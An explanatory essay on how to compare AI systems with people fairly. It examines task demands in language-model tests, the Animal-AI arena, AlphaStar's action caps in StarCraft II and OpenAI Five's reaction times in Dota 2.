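Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, noticed a more important difference. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only a sentence with no context. GPT-2's input didn't indicate that this was a grammar test. The model was only predicting how a piece of text might continue, and text on the internet contains plenty of grammatical mistakes.

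Lampinen therefore put a few example sentences in front of each test sentence. He used two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Lappin (2026) reports the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* and notes that the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received.

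| Who took the test | Preparation | Result on nested sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | Instructions, training and feedback | Above chance, with most difficulty on the inner verb |
| GPT-2, four sizes | None | Below chance in the hardest condition |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | Two example sentences | At least as good as people, and better on the more complex sentences |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | Two example sentences | Better than people on almost every structure |
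| Both Chinchilla models | Eight example sentences | Considerably better than with two |

The models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. When Lampinen reanalysed the earlier human data, he found that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at the start of the experiment.

Some of the change could be due to Chinchilla being a bigger and better model than GPT-2, but that doesn't explain the improvement between two examples and eight, where the models stayed the same and only the context differed. The experiment is good evidence that the original comparison measured preparation as well as grammar.

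Chinchilla's results on such sentences don't show that it knows grammar better than people do. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that language models do well on them because they have perfect access to every earlier word, while people have to hold the words in memory. This memory limit is a performance constraint of the kind Chomsky had in mind. People would probably make fewer mistakes if they could reread the sentence at leisure, and a fair test of grammatical competence would let them reread it.

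### Task demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for the parts of a test that are hard but unrelated to the ability being tested. A four-year-old may fail a reasoning problem because the question is confusing. Since younger children struggle more with these demands, a demanding test can make an ability seem to develop later than it does.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way:

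- For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, or read off which one it assigned a higher probability.
- For word prediction, they either asked what word was likely to come next in a passage, or read off the probability of the right word directly.
- For number-pattern analogies, the model either had to write the answer or had only to rank it above the other options.
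- For trick questions, it again had to write the answer or rank it. One question asks what a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. (The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

Where they could score answers as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the *demand gap* as a difference in log odds. If a model gets a share *a* of the easier version right and a share *b* of the demanding version, the gap is ln(*a*/(1−*a*)) − ln(*b*/(1−*b*)). They predicted that the gap would shrink as models grew. The decrease was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the trick questions. One family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested two abilities in one model at ten stages of its training, and the easier method revealed both abilities earlier.

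Word prediction is the most convincing of the three cases. In the analogy result, weak models could show a large gap without any hidden ability, because a model that can't solve analogies will still sometimes rank the right option first by luck but will almost never write the right answer by luck. The grammar result avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50% under both methods, but it has the weakest statistical support of the three.

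These were also base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The models people use today have had a great deal of that training, so asking them "Which sentence is more correct?" probably doesn't underestimate their ability as much. Tests that involve unfamiliar tools or awkward controls may underestimate it more.

### Children and AI agents in the same arena

Animal-AI is a simulated arena of walls, ramps, tunnels and coloured balls, where researchers recreate laboratory tests for animals. Players gain points by reaching green and yellow balls and lose points as time passes. In 2019 its creators ran a competition for AI agents, most of which had learned by trial and error. The agents' developers knew what objects the arena could contain but not what the tests would be.

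Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, had children aged 6 to 10 play 40 of the tests online, four from each of ten levels. They excluded every player, child or AI agent, who failed more than two of the four easiest tasks. This removed 7 of the 59 children and 24 of the 54 agents, so it probably favored the agents.

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two best agents, Ironbar and Trrrrr, each earned 49%, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children. Agents and children did about equally well on the first two levels, which required only finding food and choosing the better reward. The children did significantly better on the other eight, which included getting around obstacles and remembering where a ball had rolled out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools. Older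 children did not do significantly better than younger ones, but the study had only seven to sixteen children at each age and could easily have missed a difference. Experience with video games was related to how the children played.

The arena was the same for both sides, but a good deal else was not:

| Condition | Children | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A two-minute video and as many practice rounds as they liked | Training of unknown kind and amount |
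| Time limit | Twice the agents' limit | Standard |
| Own speed | Shown on the screen | Supplied directly as numbers |
| Learning during the test | Possible from one task to the next | None |
| Supervision | None from the researchers, so parents may have helped | Not relevant |

Voudouris and colleagues doubled the children's time limit after five adults in a pilot study ran out of time on several tasks while still learning the controls. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows whether double was too much or too little. The scoring also makes a slow, careful player look like a fast, aimless one. The overall gap of 0.27 therefore reflects controls, time and practice as well as reasoning.

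Comparing the agents' own scores across tasks is more informative. Their scores differed sharply between a simple navigation task and a similar one with oddly coloured walls, floor and ceiling. The agents had the same controls, speed and training in both, so these can't explain the difference. They had apparently learned something about colours that has nothing to do with finding food.

Two years later, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the same 40 tasks. The children did better than all three. The children had watched an introductory video, which might have given them an advantage, so the researchers gave the models an illustrated worked example with the same information and repeated the first three levels. This made no notable difference overall,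 though GPT-4o improved on two levels and Gemini got worse on two.

That result is evidence against missing instructions as the explanation, but the controls could still be responsible. The children could steer continuously, while the models had to write short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and saw one picture after each script finished. They could therefore turn past a ball without seeing it. They often lined up almost correctly and then went past the target. They were also limited to 30 scripts per task. Mecattaf and colleagues proposed letting models steer frame by frame but had not tried it. All three models are now long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems could do in the arena.

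### Changing the conditions for both sides

Lampinen and Mecattaf changed conditions only for the machines. Two 2026 experiments that Lappin describes also changed them for people, much as Bitterman varied hunger in his fish.

Ilinykh and colleagues asked people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, to write a story for a sequence of film images, using either a short prompt or a longer one that required the writer to attend to every image. They combined five measures of coherence, such as whether characters persisted, into a single score. People scored 0.50 with the short prompt and 0.48 with the long one, while the best model scored 0.45 and 0.46. The human lead therefore shrank from 0.05 to 0.02. Different people wrote for each prompt, so differences between the writers might explain such a small change.

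Jang and colleagues varied what people and models were shown before rating how natural a sentence was. Earlier work had found that people's ratings move towards the middle of the scale when they read some text first, perhaps because the extra reading takes up attention. When Jang's team showed a picture instead, people's ratings barely moved towards the middle, but the models' ratings did. The team suggests that people can ignore a picture while judging a sentence, whereas a model processes it along with the words. If so, the same picture distracts models more than it distracts people.

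Most of the evidence on output length covers only machines. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2025 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write more intermediate reasoning before answering. In another experiment, by Geiping and colleagues, a model could process a problem repeatedly without writing anything. In one problem, somebody had to buy larger jars to hold glow sticks because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. After a few rounds its leading answer was "jars", and after more rounds it was "glow sticks", which is correct. Making a model answer at once is like making a student do long division without paper, so a fair comparison would let both the model and the people work through a problem before answering, or let neither do so.

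### Can hidden competence excuse any failure?

Critics can raise the same objection here that they raised to Macphail's null hypothesis about non-human vertebrates. Whenever a machine fails, its defenders can blame the prompt, the controls or the time limit, and when one excuse is ruled out they can offer another.

Much as with animals, anyone who blames an AI system's failure on the test conditions has to say which change would restore success, so that others can test the explanation. Lampinen's explanation held up because a few example sentences were enough. In Animal-AI, the missing video did not explain the failure, since supplying its contents did not help.

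The changed test must also require the machine to use the ability being measured. A prompt that gave away the right verb would produce perfect scores on nested sentences without showing that the machine could find the verb itself. Millière and Rathkopf therefore count a task demand as an excuse for poor performance only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

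People can disagree about that second condition. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did much worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. They reported that a version of GPT-4 with such a tool could solve the shuffled puzzles, as they would expect if counting was the obstacle. But a sceptic could still say that working out how far to move along the alphabet is part of solving the puzzle, and no experiment can settle whether such counting belongs to reasoning by analogy.

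Some AI failures can't be explained by any known flaw in the comparison. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People learn one version of the task from six examples, but the best network was no better than chance on it after a million. Firestone considered his three methods for making comparisons fairer and found that none accounted for the failure. Blurry human vision couldn't explain a task on which people did better, both sides had the same two possible answers, and nothing about the shapes obviously favoured humans. Even ducklings can learn a similar task. He concluded that these networks lacked the ability, though he allowed that some other test might yet reveal it. His conclusion applies only to networks of that design trained in that way, not to the very different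 systems that came later.

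## Did AlphaStar beat StarCraft II professionals by strategy or by speed?

StarCraft II is a war game for two players. Each starts with a base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, new buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players give orders at the same time rather than taking turns, and each sees only what is near their own units and buildings. A game usually lasts about ten minutes. Players choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with its own units, and professionals usually specialise in one.

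Players call running the economy *macro* and controlling units in a fight *micro*. A player with good micro can beat a larger army by pulling damaged soldiers back just in time and aiming every gun at the weakest enemy. Speed therefore matters a great deal, and players measure it in actions per minute (APM). Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts professionals above 300. A program that beats a professional may have made better plans, or it may have carried out ordinary plans faster than any person could.

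### Ten wins, a loss and ninety anonymous games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its program AlphaStar on recorded games between people, then had many versions of it play one another, each for up to 200 years of game time. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties and sent its orders directly to the game, without using a screen or mouse.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 in private matches, first Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, and a week later Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind announced the results in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one more game and won. The version he beat had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas in the earlier games AlphaStar had seen everything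 near its units at once, wherever they were on the map.

From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European servers of Blizzard, the game's publisher, against people who had opted in to possibly facing it. It could now play all three races, and it had to view the map through the game's camera and keep to a tighter cap on its actions. The final version won 61 of 90 games.

In its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind attributed the ten wins to better decisions rather than to "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. A version that used the game's camera did almost as well as one that didn't when DeepMind rated them against its other agents.

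### Why average APM misleads

DeepMind explained five days later that TLO's figure was so high because his keyboard set-up issues commands very rapidly. It added that AlphaStar's bursts of *effective actions* were sometimes faster than either player's. Effective actions exclude commands that achieve nothing, such as sending a unit where it is already going.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used the replays to examine what each side did in its fastest moments. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. His software left out some actions, including camera movements, so these numbers aren't comparable with DeepMind's. Over their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar averaged 495 APM and MaNa 615, so MaNa looks faster on both measures.

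But MaNa reached his peak actions per minute (APM) early on, before any fighting, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. He may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while it picked off the most vulnerable enemies and lifted others off the ground to disable them. Korzekwa raised his own average from 50 to 130 APM by adding useless clicks, and played about as well as before.

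He then measured five-second peaks in 15 replays of matches between professionals, and compared them with AlphaStar's peaks against MaNa.

| Five-second peak | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | Often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals in combat | Mostly 200 to 350, with some higher |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

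AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds of combat 14 times, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa was not confident that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat, excluding useless clicks and orders to the economy. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics did.

He lists several weaknesses in his method. He decided for himself which moments counted as combat, and he is not an expert player. His software placed events a few seconds off, which is a large error for five-second measurements. He may also have missed a higher peak by the winner who reached only 215. Other flaws would, if anything, make his conclusion too cautious, because they would make people look faster in combat than they usually are. He looked for players with a reputation for speed, and the fastest human fights in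 his sample included orders to train new units, which a player can give by holding down a key.

APM also doesn't measure precision. AlphaStar selects units directly instead of aiming a mouse at them, so it would have had an advantage in combat even at MaNa's speed.

The fourth game against MaNa shows how speed can affect strategy. AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, basic ranged units that can teleport short distances. MaNa built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into groups, attacked, teleported away and attacked again until the Immortals were gone. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who used to play an earlier StarCraft casually, suspected that only a player with superhuman control of individual units could make such an army work (Irpan, 2019). The army was a good choice given AlphaStar's abilities, but a person who copied it might well lose.

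### Pietikäinen's criticism and DeepMind's answers

In a widely read essay, summarised by the website Boing Boing, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had claimed to rule this out, had failed, and most likely knew it. He suggested that AlphaStar had learned to click needlessly by imitating human players, who do so out of habit. Those clicks would have used up its allowance under a tight cap on actions, so he suspected that DeepMind had loosened the cap, and that AlphaStar had then learned to use the extra actions in bursts during battles.

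DeepMind replied that it had consulted professionals about the limits and set them to allow for both the average speed of good players and their bursts. It also published the clarification about effective actions and tightened the cap before the online games.

Korzekwa's figures support the complaint about speed, but it is harder to tell whether DeepMind knew. Irpan thought that everything the company had said was true, but that viewers had taken it as a promise that AlphaStar would do nothing a person couldn't. He guessed that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of actions per minute throughout. If he is right, people were objecting mainly to what DeepMind had said about the matches.

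The proposed cause now looks doubtful, because the later version also learned from human games yet reached a very high level under a much tighter cap on actions. Needless clicking may still have been a problem in January, since the later cap did not count duplicate actions, so an agent could repeat them without using up its allowance.

### How much a windowed cap allows

DeepMind's caps limited how many actions an agent could take within a window of time. An agent limited to *N* actions in any *W* seconds can't average more than 60*N*/*W* actions per minute, but the cap doesn't restrict how closely it can bunch those actions within the window.

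Irpan gives three limits for the January version. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind describe the later version in their 2019 paper on the online games, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

| Version | Window | Actions allowed | Highest average APM over the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 5 seconds | 50 | 600 |
| January 2019 | 15 seconds | 100 | 400 |
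| January 2019 | 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |
| Online games | 5 seconds | 22, not counting duplicates | 264 |

Under the January limits, AlphaStar could take 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, if it then waited four seconds. It could also keep up 600 APM for ten seconds, which is long enough to decide a battle. Viewers who saw the on-screen counter reach 900 or even 1,500 had therefore not caught AlphaStar breaking its limits. (The game also counts actions differently from DeepMind's cap, so the two numbers don't convert exactly.)

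The later cap still permits all 22 actions in a single second, a rate of 1,320 APM. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* that the limit applied to any five-second window, so AlphaStar couldn't put 22 actions at the end of one window and 22 more at the start of the next. DeepMind also set limits over longer windows to keep the average reasonable.

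Irpan suggested also limiting actions over a window of about one second. Based on Korzekwa's figures for combat, the limit might be about six actions, since 350 APM is 5.8 actions per second. That is probably a little strict, because people must be faster in their best single second than their average over five seconds.

### Conditions in the online games

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. They agreed on the conditions with professional players and Blizzard staff. TLO approved the result and said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He was also an adviser to the project and a co-author of the paper, so his approval is not independent.

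The camera greatly reduced the information AlphaStar received. In one of the December games, MaNa sent invisible soldiers called Dark Templars, which a person can notice only as a faint shimmer. AlphaStar's list gave their exact position as soon as they came into range, and AlphaStar immediately began building units that could reveal them. In the online games, invisible enemies appeared on the list only when they were inside the camera's view. For visible enemies outside that view, the list gave little more than their position and owner.

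AlphaStar still had some advantages. It could select its own units anywhere on the map, and Vinyals and colleagues note that it received facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. It aimed less precisely than a person, because it could target only points on a 256 by 256 grid covering the whole map.

AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed. It also decided in advance when to look next, and the gap between looks averaged about 370 milliseconds. If an event happened in the middle of an average gap, AlphaStar would respond after about 295 milliseconds, 185 until the next look and 110 to act. The response would take about 480 milliseconds if the event came just after a look, but only about 110, much faster than any person, if it came just before one. An unremarkable average delay can therefore include very fast reactions, just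 as an unremarkable average APM can include fast bursts.

Vinyals and colleagues also measured speed in the online games. The last column gives the rate that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race and player | Average APM | Average effective APM | Top 0.1% of effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 487 |
| Terran, people | 260 | 174 | 671 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 503 |
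| Protoss, people | 234 | 165 | 739 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 655 |
| Zerg, people | 317 | 205 | 1,259 |

Human players averaged more actions per minute than AlphaStar, but 65% to 71% of their actions were effective, compared with 81% to 92% of AlphaStar's. AlphaStar therefore averaged slightly more effective actions per minute with every race.

Vinyals and colleagues emphasise that AlphaStar's peaks were well below human ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The highest human peak was 4,166 effective actions a minute, or 69 a second, which is more separate decisions than anyone can make. It probably came from holding down a key to give the same order to many units, as Zerg players often do. The paper's peaks also mix combat with everything else, as the January averages did. Korzekwa's quick look at replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar is more reassuring.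 The highest peak he saw was 380 APM, outside combat.

### How good was the slower AlphaStar?

AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg.

Most ranked players are amateurs, so the percentage doesn't show how AlphaStar compared with professionals. Vinyals and colleagues give the probability that a player rated *r* beats one rated *s* as about Φ((*r* − *s*)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To check their method, they calculated TLO's rating from his last 200 matches and got 6,334. By the formula, AlphaStar would have beaten him about 46% of the time with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. In December the faster version had beaten him in all five games, although he was not playing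 his usual race.

DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity so that people would play normally, but this also kept them from preparing for its habits. But after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games, and DeepMind began switching accounts. Another clue, according to Korzekwa, was that AlphaStar never used control groups, the shortcuts every strong player uses to select units. Even so, few opponents would have known during a game that they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't measure how it would do against people who played it repeatedly.

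### Changing the cap and the camera

DeepMind also trained versions of AlphaStar under different action caps. These versions used one map and one pairing of races, and received less training than the full system. DeepMind rated each version on its results against a fixed set of AI opponents, using chess's Elo system with 0 set as the rating of a program that does nothing.

| Cap, compared with the one used online | Average APM it allows | Elo rating |
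|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No cap | No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the cap on AlphaStar's actions lowered its rating by only four points. At a tenth of the cap, or 26 actions a minute, AlphaStar can't be winning by fast clicking, yet it still rated far above the game's own "elite" computer player, which scored 603.

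More surprisingly, removing the cap made AlphaStar worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent with actions to spare keeps refining its micro and learns fewer strategies. TLO similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the new limits AlphaStar had often favoured a single type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and that its play became more varied afterwards.

These results don't show that speed is useless against people. Each version trained from the start under its own cap, so the experiment measures how the cap affects learning. A finished agent might well have played better if DeepMind had let it act faster. Also, the opponents were AI agents, which are probably harder to overwhelm with fast micro than people are.

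DeepMind tested the camera on agents trained only to imitate people, before league play. They won 96% of games against the elite computer player without the camera and 87% with it. The camera more than tripled the share of games they failed to win, from 4% to 13%.

### Why did AlphaStar lose in January?

MaNa won the live game partly by repeatedly flying a transport to the edge of AlphaStar's base, which drew AlphaStar's army back each time. Korzekwa considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss: the camera, too little training, and flaws that earlier versions also had.

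The camera restriction was an obvious possible cause of AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost after DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa observed that this version was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and split its army less readily, as one would expect of a player who can't see everything at once. However, DeepMind had rated it above 7,000 on its internal scale, almost as high as a version without the restriction. Those ratings came from games against other AI agents, though, and perhaps none of them harassed it as MaNa did.

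The camera version had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa compares it with the agents that played TLO, which had trained for about as long and lost 94% of their practice games against the agents that later beat MaNa 5–0. This comparison may overstate how much the short training weakened the camera version, which trained against a league that was already strong and so could have learned more in a week than the earlier agents did. Its internal rating was also at least as high as those of the agents that beat MaNa.

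Korzekwa suspects the camera and the short training more than existing flaws, but later evidence makes the flaws harder to dismiss. Even after 27 or 44 days of training, the strong versions that people met online still blocked themselves into their own bases with buildings, crowded into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with tactics that weren't working. These versions also used a camera, so we can't tell from them whether the December agents would have fallen for MaNa's trick.

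Chance may also have played a part. A player who wins 55% of games will win five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so a 5–0 result doesn't prove overwhelming superiority, and a loss in the next game needs no special explanation. DeepMind could have learned much more from a few extra games. It had also trained a new version without a camera for the same week. If MaNa had beaten that version with the same trick, the camera could not have been the whole explanation.

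### What the evidence shows about strategy

AlphaStar could not have won by speed alone. Earlier StarCraft programs took tens of thousands of actions a minute and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, had never beaten even strong amateurs. Controlling units quickly in a fight also takes judgement. Irpan notes that a player must constantly decide whether to attack or retreat, based on the units in view and a guess about the rest of the enemy's army. He was impressed by how well AlphaStar made these decisions, though he agreed that the fights were unfair.

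Much of AlphaStar's strategy came from people. In the simplified experiments, a version that learned without any human games rated 149, below the game's "very easy" computer player at 418. A version that only imitated people rated 936, and the full method, which kept using human games during league play, reached 1,540. Online, an agent trained by imitation alone rated above 84% of ranked players. Irpan found none of AlphaStar's strategies entirely new, but it pushed some known ideas further than people had. It built more workers than most professionals would, which slowed its expansion but left it with spares when an opponent killed some.

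The December wins therefore support the claim that AlphaStar could beat two professionals on one map with its advantages in speed and vision, but not DeepMind's claim that it won by making better decisions. The online games are better evidence about its decisions. They show that, at something close to human speed, AlphaStar chose well enough to beat most of the strong players it met, but not that it chose better than professionals do. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) reports a rough consensus that AlphaStar still had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and made up for them with very good mechanics. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that it remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

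Irpan thinks chess and Go gave people the wrong expectations, because players of those games only have to choose good moves, not execute them well. In StarCraft II, a program can win with worse moves if it executes them well enough. To show that AlphaStar was the better strategist, DeepMind would have had to match AlphaStar's speed and precision in combat to a professional's, and then let professionals play it often enough to look for weaknesses. DeepMind declared the StarCraft II challenge complete without doing so.

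## What changes when an AI must react as slowly as a human?

The dispute over AlphaStar was mainly about how many actions it could take. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters, or *heroes*, try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player usually controls a single hero, so the number of actions matters less and their timing matters more. For example, stunning an enemy just before it finishes casting a spell can decide a fight.

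OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, trained from June 2018 to April 2019 by playing against current and past versions of itself. In August 2018 it lost both its games at The International, the yearly world championship. Eight months later it beat OG, the team that had won that tournament. The reaction time OpenAI reported for the program rose from 80 to 217 milliseconds during the project.

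### What OpenAI Five could see

According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the final version of the program received about 16,000 values directly from the game at each step, including the position, health and items of every visible hero. People can find nearly all the same information, but they have to move their view around the map and click on things. The program also received some quantities already worked out, such as its distance from each unit and the time until a projectile would hit.

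The list left out a few things that people can see. In an example from OpenAI (2018), an early version had no data on where a spell was raining shrapnel, so it learned to walk out of the area when its health began to drop. Hand-written rules, rather than the neural network, bought items and controlled the courier, a unit that carries items to heroes.

OpenAI defended this interface by saying that it wanted to study planning, not vision, and that drawing every frame during training would have multiplied the computing power required. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) that knowing the state of the map is a basic human skill, since players have a small overview map and shortcut keys. Berner and colleagues did not believe the differences significantly biased the comparison with people.

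The point about vision is sound, because reading pixels has little to do with who plans better. But a person checking one side of the map can't watch a fight on the other, and OpenAI's paper reports no test in which the program had to divide its attention this way. Having to divide attention can matter, as AlphaStar's results with and without a camera showed.

### Calculating a reaction time from frames

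Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five observed every fourth frame and chose one action each time, which limited it to 450 actions a minute, though in June 2018 it averaged 150 to 170.

If an enemy appears on a frame that the program reads, it gets the information at once. If the enemy appears one frame later, the program has to wait three frames for its next reading. The average wait is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 frames. The June 2018 version could respond one frame after reading, so it could react in an average of 2.5 frames, or about 83 milliseconds.

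In the final version, the game kept running while the network computed each action, then carried out that action when the next observation was ready. This added a four-frame delay to every response.

| Wait until the program next looks | Soonest response, June 2018 | Soonest response, final version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 frames | 1 frame (33 ms) | 5 frames (167 ms) |
| 1 frame | 2 frames (67 ms) | 6 frames (200 ms) |
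| 2 frames | 3 frames (100 ms) | 7 frames (233 ms) |
| 3 frames | 4 frames (133 ms) | 8 frames (267 ms) |
| Average | 2.5 frames (83 ms) | 6.5 frames (217 ms) |

Slowing the program's reactions brought them closer to human speed. It also saved computing power, because the game and the network no longer had to wait for each other.

Berner and colleagues compare the program's 217 milliseconds with a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds, though they think people react more slowly than that during a Dota game. The human figure comes from controlled experiments in which people usually know what signal to expect and how to respond, while the program's figure is the average time before it could first respond to any visible event. Human players also often take a second or two to decide when to use an important spell, while the program still needs only a few hundred milliseconds, according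 to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018).

### Complaints about instant interrupts

Before a public match on 5 August 2018, OpenAI announced that it had raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. The opponents were five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. According to OpenAI (2018), the program won the first two games in 22 and 25 minutes. It lost the third after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it.

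The journalist Matthew Gault argued that the program won because of restrictive rules and "an inhuman advantage", according to Slashdot's summary of his article, *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*. One of the players, MoonMeander, gave an example in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. He was about to kill an enemy hero when the courier arrived with a healing item, which the hero used at once. He was sure no person could have done that.

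That may well be true, but it isn't good evidence of fast reactions. The courier was on its way, so the program could have prepared to use the item when it arrived, just as a drummer hits a cymbal on the beat by anticipating it.

Interrupting an enemy's unexpected attack does depend on reaction time. In a forum thread started by the pseudonymous writer gwern later that month, players argued about how quickly OpenAI Five had disabled the hero Axe. One thought the 200-millisecond figure was obviously false. Another accepted it but still found the interrupts superhuman and unfair. A third said someone had already checked an earlier match by counting frames, and a linked discussion reported that the spell in question was within the limit.

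Both sides could be right, because a program can have an ordinary average reaction time but be unusually consistent. Suppose an enemy's spell takes 300 milliseconds to cast. The final version of OpenAI Five could always respond within 267 milliseconds, so it could interrupt that spell every time. A person who averages 250 milliseconds will sometimes take 350, and much longer when looking elsewhere. Mike Cook, an AI and games researcher whom gwern quotes, described the program as having a "human-comparable reaction time, but superhuman information processing".

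A fairer delay would therefore vary as much as a person's does, and would be longer for events outside the part of the map the program was attending to. OpenAI would have needed measurements of professionals' reaction times during real games to set such a delay, but Berner and colleagues found little reliable data of that kind.

### Did fast reactions win the matches?

OpenAI said in 2018 that the longer reaction time had not noticeably changed how the program played, because its strength came from teamwork rather than reflexes. Later results partly support this. At The International, with a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds, the program lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and then to Chinese Legends. Cook thought that in the first game the bots were "bad at the big decisions" but "surgical" in the small ones.

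On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG 2–0. Its reactions were no faster than in August, so they can't explain its improvement, which OpenAI attributed to using eight times as much computing power for training. Irpan (2019), who had criticised AlphaStar's fights as unfair, thought that OpenAI Five now looked like a player with very good mechanics rather than superhuman ones. He also noted that one ranking placed OG only 11th at the time, but the program had also won all ten of its private games against three other professional teams since October.

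None of this shows that OpenAI Five would have won with slower reactions. OpenAI could have tested a range of delays, as Bitterman tested a range of hunger levels in fish. One more four-frame step would have raised the average reaction time to 350 milliseconds, and two more would have raised it to 483. If versions trained with those delays still beat professionals, reflexes could not have been the reason for the wins. OpenAI's paper reports no such experiment.

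The professionals were also playing a reduced version of the game. Dota 2 had 117 heroes, and OpenAI Five could play 17 of them. That leaves 4,900,896 ways to pick two teams of five, compared with about 22 quadrillion in the full game. With so few line-ups, OpenAI could calculate the program's chance of winning with each one in advance and use the results to choose heroes. After OG's first pick in the opening game, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%. OG had learned to choose from all 117 heroes, and much of that knowledge was useless in the reduced game. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower in the early stages, which suggests that OpenAI could have used a larger pool, but they didn't test whether this held later in training.

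The rules also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, including illusions (copies of a hero). Berner and colleagues give technical complexity as the reason. The players told PC Gamer that OpenAI had also worried that the program would control the copies too perfectly. One of the players, Merlini, pointed out that the rule also meant the program never had to work out which enemy was real.

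From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the program. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins for the program, and these made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. Without them, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so the rule made little difference unless people abandoned many games they could have won.

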